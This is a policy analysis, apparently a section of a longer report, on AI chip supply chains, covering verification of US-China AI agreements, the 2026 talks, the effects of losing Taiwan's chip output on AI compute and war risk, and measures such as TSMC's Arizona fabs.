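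| Cloud reporting | Washington can demand it from buyers of American chips | Only local governments can demand it |
| On-chip verification | Inspectors have a few, mostly American, designs to examine | Foreign inspectors need access to Chinese designs too |

Huawei's chip output is tiny beside Nvidia's, but for an agreement on dangerous AI, the total computing power Huawei produces matters more than its share. Its 2026 chips, equal to about 880,000 H100s, would in principle be enough for 88 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

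Two facts make a second supply chain less alarming. Huawei's 2025 system needed more than twice as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same amount of arithmetic, so a Chinese data center of a given capability should be easier to find by satellite. China's supply chain is also concentrated, so inspectors would need to watch only a few more plants, mainly those of SMIC and CXMT. The problem would be manageable if China agreed to let inspectors in.

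But China would have to agree. While it depends on foreign chips, the United States can offer supplies in return for inspections, but a self-sufficient China would need another reason to accept them. ASML's business in China also gives outsiders a rough idea of how much Chinese fabs can produce, because the company knows how many machines it has sold them and which spare parts they order. If the MATCH Act ended that business, foreign governments would know less about Chinese output just as that output became more important.

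### When security features drive buyers away

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to allow H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and said American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that building them in would help hackers.

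Beijing may have used the accusation partly as an excuse, since it already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, a proposed American law gave Chinese officials a security argument against American chips before any chip had the feature. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing for DigiChina in May 2026, describes a dispute within China between AI companies that want Nvidia's chips and security officials who will accept them only as a stopgap. Mandatory tracking would help the officials win. It might also worry buyers in other countries, whose data centers would have to respond to an American-approved server.

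Location checks can therefore help enforce export controls while making an agreement with China harder. Beijing doesn't have to trust the feature for Washington to catch smugglers in Malaysia, but an agreement works only if each government believes the other's chips report accurately and have no hidden functions. One way around this problem is to put the monitoring outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers devices that inspect network traffic and sensors that measure how much computing a data center does. Each government could examine this equipment before installing it, and it might work on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether these methods can cover every case.

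### Could two ecosystems be safer than one?

A divided supply chain has some advantages for safety. If most of the world's AI ran on one company's chips, a flaw in the chips' firmware could expose nearly all of it to the same attack. Separate designs would limit the damage, but only slightly while both countries use the same frameworks and download the same models.

A second source of chips also limits one government's power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through compute. A government that could see and switch off most of the world's accelerators could use that ability against political opponents or commercial rivals as well as dangerous projects. A country that has lost access to American chips may see this as a more immediate danger than a badly designed AI model.

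A divided chip supply chain does not by itself make an AI agreement impossible to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union shared no missile suppliers, yet under a 1987 arms control treaty American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Both governments wanted the treaty and accepted equally intrusive inspections. AI chips would be harder to monitor, because there are millions of them and companies use them for ordinary business.

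The case against a split is that rivalry may lead developers to test their models less. In a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competing teams can neglect safety to finish first. The risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and their hostility to each other. It can also rise when teams know more about each other's progress, because teams in a close race learn that they could win by cutting corners. Monitoring could therefore increase the risk if it reveals how close rivals are without limiting what they may build.

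American officials talk about AI as a race. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won it. Supporters of chip controls reply that a large lead gives American companies time to be careful. That is possible, but the companies would have to use that time for testing, and the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind in December. There is little direct evidence either way, since developers rarely explain publicly why they shortened a test.

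### The 2026 talks

Lee says much of the new interest in talks came from the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company made available only to selected users in the spring. Chinese officials first dismissed it as hype, then began to worry that American companies would have such tools while Chinese networks remained exposed. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the two governments discussed a protocol on AI safety.

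US and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in September, alongside trade negotiations. Pao had reported that the expected agenda included AI-directed cyberattacks, threat intelligence sharing between AI companies, and distillation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

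On November 10, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A week after Bessent's speech, it was still not public who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

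The remote-access rule came out on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting despite the new friction over chips. Xi called for coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could hold the technology back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden made a similar commitment that covered only nuclear weapons.

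Chip disputes have thus damaged these talks less than some other disputes have damaged arms control. In July 2024, for example, China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over US arms sales to Taiwan. But the AI commitments of 2026 are fairly easy to keep during a chip war, because a government can send a warning or describe its testing methods without revealing how many accelerators it has. A limit on training would require that information, which both governments now treat as a matter of national security.

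## What losing Taiwan's chip output would do to AI and to the risk of war

An earthquake would probably stop Taiwan's chip plants for days or weeks, while a long blockade or an invasion could stop them for years. Data centers would keep running on the accelerators they already have, but the world's AI compute would almost stop growing. American AI companies would lose far more new chips than Chinese companies would, but two years later they would still have several times as many chips. China's aims in Taiwan are mainly political, so chips are more likely to affect when a war starts and how the United States responds than to cause one.

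### How production could stop

Taiwan's plants have recovered quickly from earthquakes. On April 3, 2024, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake, the island's strongest in 25 years, struck near Hualien on the east coast. TSMC evacuated some fabs, but within 10 hours it had more than 70% of its equipment running again, and more than 80% in its newest fabs. It reported no damage to its EUV machines and estimated the loss at about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million), less than 0.5% of that quarter's revenue.

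The Hualien earthquake was a fairly mild test, because a mountain range separates Hualien from the fabs. In January 2025 a much weaker earthquake (magnitude 6.4), closer to TSMC's fabs in Tainan, cost the company NT$5.3 billion. The Tainan fabs make most of the processors for AI accelerators, and a strong earthquake directly under them could stop production for months. TSMC's other Taiwanese fabs are in cities up to about 250 km away, so one earthquake is unlikely to stop production at all of them.

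A cut in imported fuel would affect the whole island. Taiwan imports 97% of its energy and gets about half its electricity from natural gas, which arrives by ship as a very cold liquid and is hard to store. SETN's *封鎖啟示錄*, a Taiwanese news feature that uses government data, reports that Taiwan had enough gas in stock for 11 days and enough oil for five months as of February 2026. TVBS's *紐時示警中共「準封鎖」！台灣天然氣僅撐11天 賴總統急兵推* (2026) still put the gas stock at 11 days or more in July.

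Those 11 days of gas assume normal use, and the stock would last about three weeks if the government halved consumption. Coal, renewables and a little nuclear power provide 48% of Taiwan's electricity, and TSMC uses roughly 10%, so the government could keep the fabs running without gas if it accepted blackouts elsewhere. TSMC's suppliers of chemicals, industrial gases and water would need power too. In blockade war games that CSIS published in 2025, coal lasted about seven weeks. Fuel reserves alone therefore don't determine how long chip production could continue. Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026), a review from a little-known risk-analysis site, avoids giving a single number of days for the energy system.

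In 2026, the Iran war cut off gas from Qatar, which had supplied about 30% of Taiwan's gas, and Taiwan bought gas elsewhere. *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the government brought its winter fuel planning forward in July, when the fighting spread to the Red Sea, but that domestic supply stayed stable. But the shock was expensive. Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget* describes a $19.8 billion package, nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment.

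In October, Taiwan's state gas company agreed to invest up to $4.4 billion in an Alaskan gas project and buy 6 million tons a year from it, about a quarter of Taiwan's current gas imports. The economy ministry likes the direct route across the Pacific, according to Enerdata's *Taiwan will invest USD4.4bn in the Alaska LNG project (US)* (2026). The route would help if another war closed the Strait of Hormuz, but not if China closed Taiwan's ports.

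China could restrict shipping to Taiwan through a quarantine or a blockade. In a quarantine, its coast guard would inspect or turn back ships bound for Taiwan and call it law enforcement. In a blockade, its armed forces would close the ports, which is an act of war. According to TVBS, Chinese coast guard ships expanded their patrols east of Taiwan in 2026 and simulated a blockade, and Taiwan responded with energy-crisis exercises. A Chinese military exercise called Justice Mission 2025 also simulated blockades of key ports, according to the data site Voronoi.

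A quarantine might not stop chip production. Chips leave Taiwan by air, and China could let fuel and chemicals through while turning back weapons. Its leverage would come from threatening to tighten the restrictions. A full blockade would probably stop the fabs within weeks, and they would need time afterward to clean and recalibrate their equipment.

An invasion would do the most lasting damage. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, expects China to plan for a quick victory. But even a quick victory probably wouldn't give China a working TSMC. The fabs depend on foreign parts, chemicals, software and engineers, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely.

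| Event | How long leading-edge production might stop | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Strong earthquake | Days to weeks; months if it struck under Tainan | Distance from the fabs |
| Loss of one gas exporter | Probably not at all | Gas available elsewhere |
| Quarantine | Perhaps not at all | Whether China lets fuel and chemicals through |
| Blockade | From a few weeks in until after it ends | Coal stocks and who gets electricity |
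| Invasion | Years | Damage, sanctions and the loss of engineers |

These durations are rough judgments, except that the first has some evidence from past earthquakes and the second from 2026.

### The estimated economic loss

The newest detailed estimate comes from Bloomberg Economics, which in February 2026 modeled a Chinese invasion in which the United States intervened. It expects the world to lose $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of output, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. The losses vary widely by economy:

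| Economy | Loss of GDP in the first year |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% |
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |

An earlier version, from January 2024, put the cost of a war at $10 trillion and of a blockade at $5 trillion, according to MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024). Taiwan News reports that these figures included lost chip supplies, disrupted shipping, sanctions and tariffs, and the effect on financial markets.

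The total therefore includes a lot of damage that would occur even if every fab survived. Chips appear to cause most of South Korea's loss. Asia Business Daily lists losses of 15.5% from semiconductors, 6% from trade and 1.5% from finance, which add up to the 23%.

The 2026 estimate is probably too low for AI because it leaves out lower investment in AI and the loss of Chinese minerals, and covers only one year. Bloomberg Economics considers a war unlikely and a blockade even less likely, because China has many ways to put pressure on Taiwan without fighting.

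### AI compute as a stock fed by a flow

An interruption in Taiwan's chip output would cut deliveries of new accelerators but would not affect those already in data centers. The effect would depend on how fast the number of installed accelerators had been growing and how fast they fail.

New AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months, according to Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). If that continues, total capacity will also double every nine months. This is consistent with the past year, when the world's AI compute grew by a factor of 2.6.

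Meta reported that, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty processors caused 148 interruptions and faulty memory caused 72. That is a failure rate of roughly 9% of the chips a year. The rate of permanent loss is probably lower, because technicians can reset or repair some faulty chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* describes chip lifetimes as controversial but expects retirements to have little effect on the total stock.

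If today's stock is 100 chips and doubles every nine months, it grows at a continuous rate of 92% a year (ln 2 ÷ 0.75). Replacing failed chips takes another 9%, so new chips must arrive at a rate of about 101 a year. A 90% cut in supply leaves about 10 a year, barely enough to replace the roughly 9 that fail.

| | Today | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 100 | 252 | 635 |
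| New supply stays at a tenth of today's rate | 100 | 101 | 102 |
| New supply is always a tenth of what it would have been | 100 | 107 | 139 |

With new supply stuck at a tenth of today's rate, the world would have 40% of the planned compute after one year and 16% after two. The last row is based on a more optimistic assumption, that surviving plants expand as fast as the whole industry would have. A 90% cut roughly matches TSMC's share of leading-edge production, although some of its output now comes from Arizona. Chips that had already left Taiwan would reduce the shortfall. Three months' worth, at the normal delivery rate, would raise the middle row to about 125 at both dates.

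Existing models would keep running and would probably keep getting cheaper. If better methods multiplied the useful work each chip does by 2.8 every year, as Epoch AI estimated for training, the existing stock of chips would do nearly eight times as much after two years. With new chips as well, the gain would be about 50-fold. The eightfold gain may be optimistic, because researchers need chips to find better methods.

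Losing Taiwan's chip output would limit AI agents more than these totals suggest. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its raw computing power. The measure counts memory and the links between chips, which improve with each generation. Another two years at that pace would multiply the capacity by 21, and most of the gain would have to come from chips that nobody has made yet.

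### What would run short first

Buyers would first compete for new chips, and makers of phones and PCs would probably lose because AI companies can already outbid them. Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI absorbs resources as non-AI semiconductors face prolonged downturn*, reports economist Duncan Meldrum's warning that the concentration of growth in cloud AI is putting pressure on the rest of the chip market. In its war scenario, Bloomberg Economics expects iPhone sales to fall by 90% and worldwide smartphone sales by as much as 80%.

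A few companies would then decide who could use the existing accelerators. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They would have little spare capacity to share, because demand for AI output already seems to be growing much faster than supply, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports.

Free users would probably face limits early, since they bring in little money. Prices would rise for everyone else, and cloud companies would favor large customers with long contracts. Small developers who rent by the hour could lose access.

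Whether companies would cut training or services first is less certain. Services bring in money immediately, which matters more in a recession, but a company that stopped training could fall behind. With almost no new chips for sale, a company could expand training only by moving chips from its services or renting them from others. Leading AI labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could still grow by outbidding others for the rest. That would concentrate AI development in even fewer companies.

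Countries with few accelerators would be in a weak position. About 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and the US government could tell American companies to serve domestic users first.

### How armed forces would fare

Most weapons use older and simpler chips than AI accelerators do. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress, says modern militaries depend on these older chips and warns that Chinese overproduction could drive other manufacturers out of business. Taiwan is also a large producer of older chips, so if its plants stopped, China would be one of the main remaining sources, possibly while at war with the United States.

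Weapons already in service would keep working, and armed forces can store years' worth of small, cheap parts. Building replacement weapons would be harder. The F-35 fighter, for example, uses programmable chips that TSMC makes for AMD. But the Pentagon buys only around 1–2% of the chips sold in the United States. The Defense Production Act also lets it put its orders ahead of commercial ones, although this won't help when an order needs a factory that no longer works.

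Military AI depends on the same commercial data centers as civilian AI. The Pentagon buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under 2022 contracts worth up to $9 billion. A war would increase its need to analyze satellite images, defend networks and plan supplies. The Pentagon uses a small share of total compute, so the government could take what it needed from civilian users.

Replacing destroyed data centers would be the greater problem. At the current rate of supply, chipmakers could replace 1% of the stock of AI chips in about four days. After a 90% cut in supply, they would need more than a month, with no chips left to replace those that fail in normal use. Scarcity would therefore give an enemy more reason to strike commercial data centers, which are large, visible and not built to withstand attack.

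China's armed forces have relied on commercial chips too. In 2022, CSET identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchasing records, nearly all of them designed by American companies. Domestic chips have probably replaced many of them since, but no good public count exists.

### Would the United States or China lose more?

American AI companies depend much more on Taiwan for new chips than Chinese companies do. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers. TSMC also makes OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño. Huawei's main supplier of new processors, SMIC, is in mainland China.

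The United States starts with a big lead, however. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 is in China. If the world's stock reaches about 55 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, China would have about 5.5 million at that share and the United States about 40 million, a ratio of seven to one. If Taiwan then stopped producing chips, Huawei might add a million H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese memory. After two years, the ratio would be about six to one if the United States could still get enough chips to replace those that failed, and about five to one if it got no new chips at all.

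An interruption would thus mostly freeze the American lead. Without one, the American stock would grow about sixfold in those two years, and China could not keep up using its own chips. An interruption would therefore cause China to miss out on less growth than the United States.

These figures assume that Chinese fabs could work normally during a war. The fabs still need ASML's parts and Japanese chemicals, and supplies of both would probably stop. Chinese companies would also lose much of the computing they rent in Southeast Asia, either to sanctions or to higher bidders. But Chinese labs have done well with far less compute, so a frozen ratio might suit them.

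Economic estimates, however, suggest that China would lose more than the United States. Bloomberg Economics expects China's GDP to fall by 11% and America's by 6.6%. Epoch AI researcher Daniel Carey likewise finds China 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States. Stewart (2026) explains in *The Epoch Brief* that $15.20 of every $1,000 spent on final goods in China goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States.

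Carey's measure is a poor guide to the effects on AI, though, because it covers all kinds of chips, including those made in China, and uses data from 2022. It also measures spending rather than how hard the chips are to replace. China would probably lose a larger share of its economy than the United States would, while the United States would probably lose more of its planned AI growth.

### Does dependence on Taiwan's chips deter a war?

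A rough inequality helps to compare the arguments. An attack looks worthwhile to Beijing if

*p* × (*U* + *F*) + *D* > *W* + *S*

Here *p* is the chance that China wins control of Taiwan, *U* is the political value of unification, and *F* is the value of capturing working chip plants. *D* is what China gains if its rivals lose Taiwan's chips. *W* is China's losses from the war, including any fight with the United States, and *S* is what China loses without those chips. Nobody can measure these terms reliably, but each argument about chips and war is about a change in a different one.

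The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it. The journalist Craig Addison popularized the phrase around 2000. On this view, China would hold back from attacking because it needs the chips (raising *S*), and the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs them too (raising *W*). Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on AI chips could strengthen the shield by giving Washington a bigger stake in Taiwan's security.

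China still has a large stake in Taiwan's chip output. Bloomberg Economics expects Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi, Vivo, Oppo and Honor to struggle without Taiwan's chips. China also profits from the American AI boom, because its growth this year depends on hardware exports, which depend on American data-center construction (Hsiao 2026, *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports*). If TSMC stopped making processors, much of that construction would stop too.

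There is little direct evidence that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from invasion. China did not invade in the decades before the island made advanced chips, so the peace since then does not prove that chips are the reason. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it earned a lot from selling gas to Europe. American dependence on Taiwan's chips may also deter China less than it seems to. It gives the United States a strong reason to prevent a war, but once the fabs had stopped, continuing to fight would not quickly restore production.

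In *Broken Nest*, a 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. They suggested an automatic mechanism, so that Beijing could not hope Taiwan would change its mind at the last minute, and a plan to evacuate skilled engineers. They thought this could deter China without the threat of a war between great powers.

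The proposal removes *F* from the inequality, but *F* may already be close to zero. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. But that same year Chen Wenling, an economist at a research center linked to the Chinese government, said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Her view was not official policy.

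The threat is also hard to believe. Taiwan would be destroying its most valuable industry and hurting its allies when it most needed them. Taiwan's defense minister rejected the idea in 2023, after an American congressman raised it, and said the armed forces would not tolerate an attack on Taiwanese facilities. The AI boom adds another problem, because destroying the plants would help Beijing if it wanted American chip supplies to end.

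### Could chips give China a reason to attack?

Some critics think export controls have made war more attractive by reducing *S*. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that China has less reason to protect TSMC if it cannot buy TSMC's best chips. He would rather keep China dependent on those chips.

This is broadly right but easy to overstate, because the controls cover AI accelerators and other advanced designs, while China still gets large numbers of phone processors and other chips from Taiwan. Beijing is also choosing to reduce *S*. Chinese regulators are considering barring companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

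Thompson also makes a more alarming argument, about *D*. If AI becomes decisive for military or economic power and China is losing the race, China may want the plants destroyed even if it gains nothing else. Missiles could do enough damage without an invasion. Historians call a similar pattern preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later.

In the stock-and-flow example, such an attack would work slowly. Six months after losing 90% of new supply, the world would have 37% less compute than planned, and after two years 84% less. If Beijing thought the decisive stage of AI was a few months away, destroying the plants would come too late, because the United States would keep its existing stock. The attack makes more sense if Beijing expects that stage to be years away, but then it could also hope to catch up peacefully.

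China is also not clearly losing, since its best models are only months behind. It has less risky ways to slow a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expects a threatened state to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Cyberattacks on data centers would be less likely than missiles to start a major war. An attack on Taiwan would raise *W* enormously. The United States might also destroy SMIC's plants in return, which would remove China's relative advantage.

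### How much chips matter beside politics

All these arguments could matter little if *U* and *W* are much larger than the other terms. The Council on Foreign Relations takes roughly this view. It points out that China sought Taiwan long before advanced AI existed, that Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to unification, and that in May he called Taiwan the most important issue in relations with the United States. It also argues that if Xi mainly wanted the chip plants, he would not be steering Chinese companies away from them.

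China's push for chip independence is evidence against a plan to capture TSMC, but it doesn't show that Beijing would mind losing the company's plants. A government that expected a war to destroy them would also want its companies to stop relying on them. The push also makes sense as protection against American controls, so it is weak evidence about plans for war.

Politics still explains better than chips why China might attack. Chinese leaders claimed Taiwan when it had no chip industry, and they would almost certainly keep claiming it if every fab moved away. But a lasting aim cannot explain why a government would act in one year and not another. The timing probably depends most on military strength, events in Taiwan and expected American behavior, though chips could tip a close decision by changing *S* and *D*.

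AI has increased Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It wants the United States to cite its dependence on Taiwan's chips when arguing for stability to American business and Beijing. That dependence could also make Washington more willing to compromise under pressure. If China quarantined Taiwan, it could offer to let chips and fuel through in return for political concessions, and the United States would have to weigh Taiwan's interests against its own AI industry.

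The balance could become more dangerous if China stopped needing Taiwan's chips while the United States still did, which would make *S* small and *D* large. China is unlikely to stop needing them before the early 2030s, because its fabs still need ASML's machines and its accelerators are short of memory. How much the United States will need Taiwan by then depends partly on how quickly new plants open elsewhere.

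## Measures to make the supply chain more resilient, and what they buy

New chip plants outside Taiwan will protect little AI chip production before about 2029, because processors made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging. Stocks of minerals and gases are cheap and could help within a year, while a reserve of finished AI chips would cost far more and add almost no resilience. Agreements among allies have brought some money into mineral refining, but many of the new refining plants will not reach steady output until 2028–2030. None of these measures does much to reduce the world's dependence on Dutch lithography machines and Japanese chip materials.

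| Measure | Dependence it reduces | When it starts to matter | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Arizona | Taiwanese processors and packaging | About 2029 | $6.6 billion grant, plus tax credits |
| TSMC's second plant in Japan | Taiwanese processors | 2028 | ¥730 billion ($5 billion) in subsidies |
| Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry | Taiwan, and TSMC as a company | About 2030 | ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) in public support |
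| TSMC's joint plant in Dresden | Older chips from Asia | Late 2027 | €5 billion in subsidies |
| Mineral refineries and magnet plants | Chinese refining | 2027 to the early 2030s | $60 billion over a decade for magnet rare earths |
| Mineral and gas stocks | Any supplier, for months or years | Within a year | $120 million for three years of US gallium |
| Reserve of AI chips | Any chipmaker, for months | At once | $68 billion for three months of Nvidia's output |

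### American subsidies and tariffs

The United States had about 37% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and about 10% in 2022. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to build more. By January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). About 59% of the award money was for leading-edge processors and 20% for leading-edge memory.

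For the largest projects, a tax credit is now worth more than the grants. It covers 35% of the cost of building and equipping a plant, but only if construction begins before December 31, 2026. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on 12 American facilities, an average of about $22 billion each. At that average, the credit could be worth up to $7.7 billion per facility, more than TSMC's entire grant. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, less than four weeks before the deadline.

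Subsidies have not made plants open on time. Micron moved the opening of its first New York fab from 2028 to 2030, and Intel moved its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030. Companies blamed slow federal payments, a shortage of skilled workers and weak demand. Strong demand can make a plant open sooner. TSMC first planned to open its second Arizona fab in 2026, postponed the opening to 2028, and then brought it forward to 2027 because of AI orders. TSMC has no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion of its American investment and says the pace will depend on the market.

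In August 2025 the US government converted Intel's CHIPS funding into a 9.9% stake in the company, which is the only American one with a leading-edge chipmaking process. The deal also released Intel from the construction milestones attached to its commercial award, so the government can no longer withhold that money if a plant is late.

Tariffs give chipmakers another reason to build in the United States. The 25% tariff of January 2026 exempts chips for American data centers, so it barely affects where AI companies buy. The threat of wider tariffs is a stronger incentive. Under a trade agreement from the same month, a Taiwanese company building an American plant can import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of chip tariffs. Once the plant opens, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. For a plant designed to make 100,000 wafers a year, the allowance would be 250,000 wafers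 during construction and 150,000 afterward. To keep importing as many wafers tariff-free, the company would have to start another plant.

According to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the CHIPS program, the agreement also provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring suppliers to the United States. Taiwan describes the second sum as credit guarantees, which back loans and may not lead to new plants. NIST also attributes TSMC's extra $100 billion to the agreement, so these totals probably overlap.

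### What Arizona protects now

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). These include Nvidia's Blackwell processors, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*. The second fab should start making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned (张). TSMC is due to move equipment into the third fab in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and expects to make 2 nm chips there by the end of the decade.

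The fifth fab has no public opening date. The first took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. At that pace, the fifth would open in mid-2030.

An accelerator needs more than a processor, so the rest of its path matters too:

| Step | If Taiwan stopped in December 2026 | If Taiwan stopped around 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Arizona could continue | Arizona and Japan could continue |
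| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea could continue, but SK Hynix's newest type needs Taiwanese base dies | The same, unless TSMC makes those dies abroad |
| Substrate | Japanese plants could continue | The same |
| Advanced packaging | Very little capacity elsewhere | Arizona could continue |
| Server assembly | Texas and Mexico could continue | The same |

Four of the five steps could continue at least partly today, but almost no leading accelerators would be finished. TSMC does about 90% of the industry's advanced packaging, according to the Taiwanese news site Domino Theory, and nearly all of its capacity is in Taiwan. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Bruce Bateman, a chip consultant cited by Domino Theory, expects the plant to be complete in 2028 and to need at least another year to reach good yields. Amkor, an American packaging company, has postponed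 its Arizona plant from 2027 to 2028.

A rough calculation shows how much the packaging plants could add. TSMC originally planned its first Arizona fab for 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, about 7% of the world's leading-edge supply in 2025. Apple says it will get more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026. If each wafer yields about 750 chips, Apple will use around 133,000 wafers, leaving roughly 100,000 for everyone else.

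Suppose all 100,000 went into accelerators. The four largest AI chip designers used about 400,000 processor wafers in 2025, so Arizona could supply a quarter of what they needed that year. By Epoch AI's figures, each processor wafer requires about 1.25 wafers of packaging. Packaging all of Arizona's processors would therefore take about 10,400 packaging wafers a month:

| Packaging capacity outside Taiwan | Accelerators finished without Taiwan, as a share of 2025 output |
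|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5,000 wafers a month | 12% |
| 10,400 wafers a month or more | 25% |

In an emergency, the US government could order TSMC to make accelerators on Apple's share of the wafers, which would raise the ceiling to 60%. The second fab would raise it further. But AI companies will need many more chips in 2029 than in 2025, so the same output would then cover a much smaller share of demand.

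Intel could provide some protection sooner, because it already does advanced packaging in New Mexico. But a designer has to adapt its accelerator to Intel's method and test it before an interruption begins.

American plants should also help supply the ordinary processors that AI servers need. AMD has validated its fifth-generation server processors in Phoenix. It already sells the sixth generation and plans to make those 2 nm chips in Phoenix too, but it has given no date.

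In 2024, the US government expected TSMC's plans to put the country on course to make 20% of the world's leading-edge chips by 2030 (Biden, 2024, *Statement from President Joe Biden on CHIPS and Science Act Preliminary Agreement*). That looks achievable if Intel and Samsung also fill their American fabs. TSMC once put the planned capacity of its first two Arizona fabs at 600,000 wafers a year, about 18% of the world's 2025 supply. That share will shrink as Taiwan expands, so reaching 20% also requires the third fab to open on time.

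### The price of making chips in Arizona

TSMC expects its plants abroad to reduce its gross margin by almost two percentage points in 2026, and by three or four in later years as more American fabs start up. Its revenue should be about $176 billion in 2026, so two points would be about $3.5 billion, and three or four would be $5–7 billion at that revenue. Some of that is the temporary cost of starting new production lines.

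Customers pay part of the difference. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more. This adds little to the price of an AI accelerator. If a $20,000 wafer yields enough processors for 19 accelerators that sell for $40,000 each, a 20% premium adds $4,000 to the wafer and about $210 to each accelerator, or 0.5% of its price. AI companies can easily afford the premium, but a maker of cheap phones might not be able to.

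A more serious objection to duplicating fabs is that the new ones depend on the same suppliers. An Arizona fab uses ASML's machines, Japanese photoresist and Korean memory, just as a Taiwanese fab does. Its packages will need the same Japanese insulating film and glass cloth. If Nittobo's glass plants burned down, TSMC's $265 billion investment would not increase the supply of substrates.

The CHIPS Act has done little about this problem. In the Congressional Research Service's list of final awards, six companies that mainly supply materials, parts or equipment to other manufacturers got about $930 million, less than 3% of the total. One of them, Absolics, is developing glass substrates that could eventually replace some of the substrates used now. None of the awards is for a photoresist or insulating-film plant.

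Small inputs would be fairly cheap to protect. Nittobo's main expansion costs around ¥15 billion ($100 million), less than 1% of the cost of one TSMC facility in Arizona. Since slow testing is the main obstacle, governments could pay chipmakers to test a second supplier's material now, even if the chipmakers had no immediate plans to buy it.

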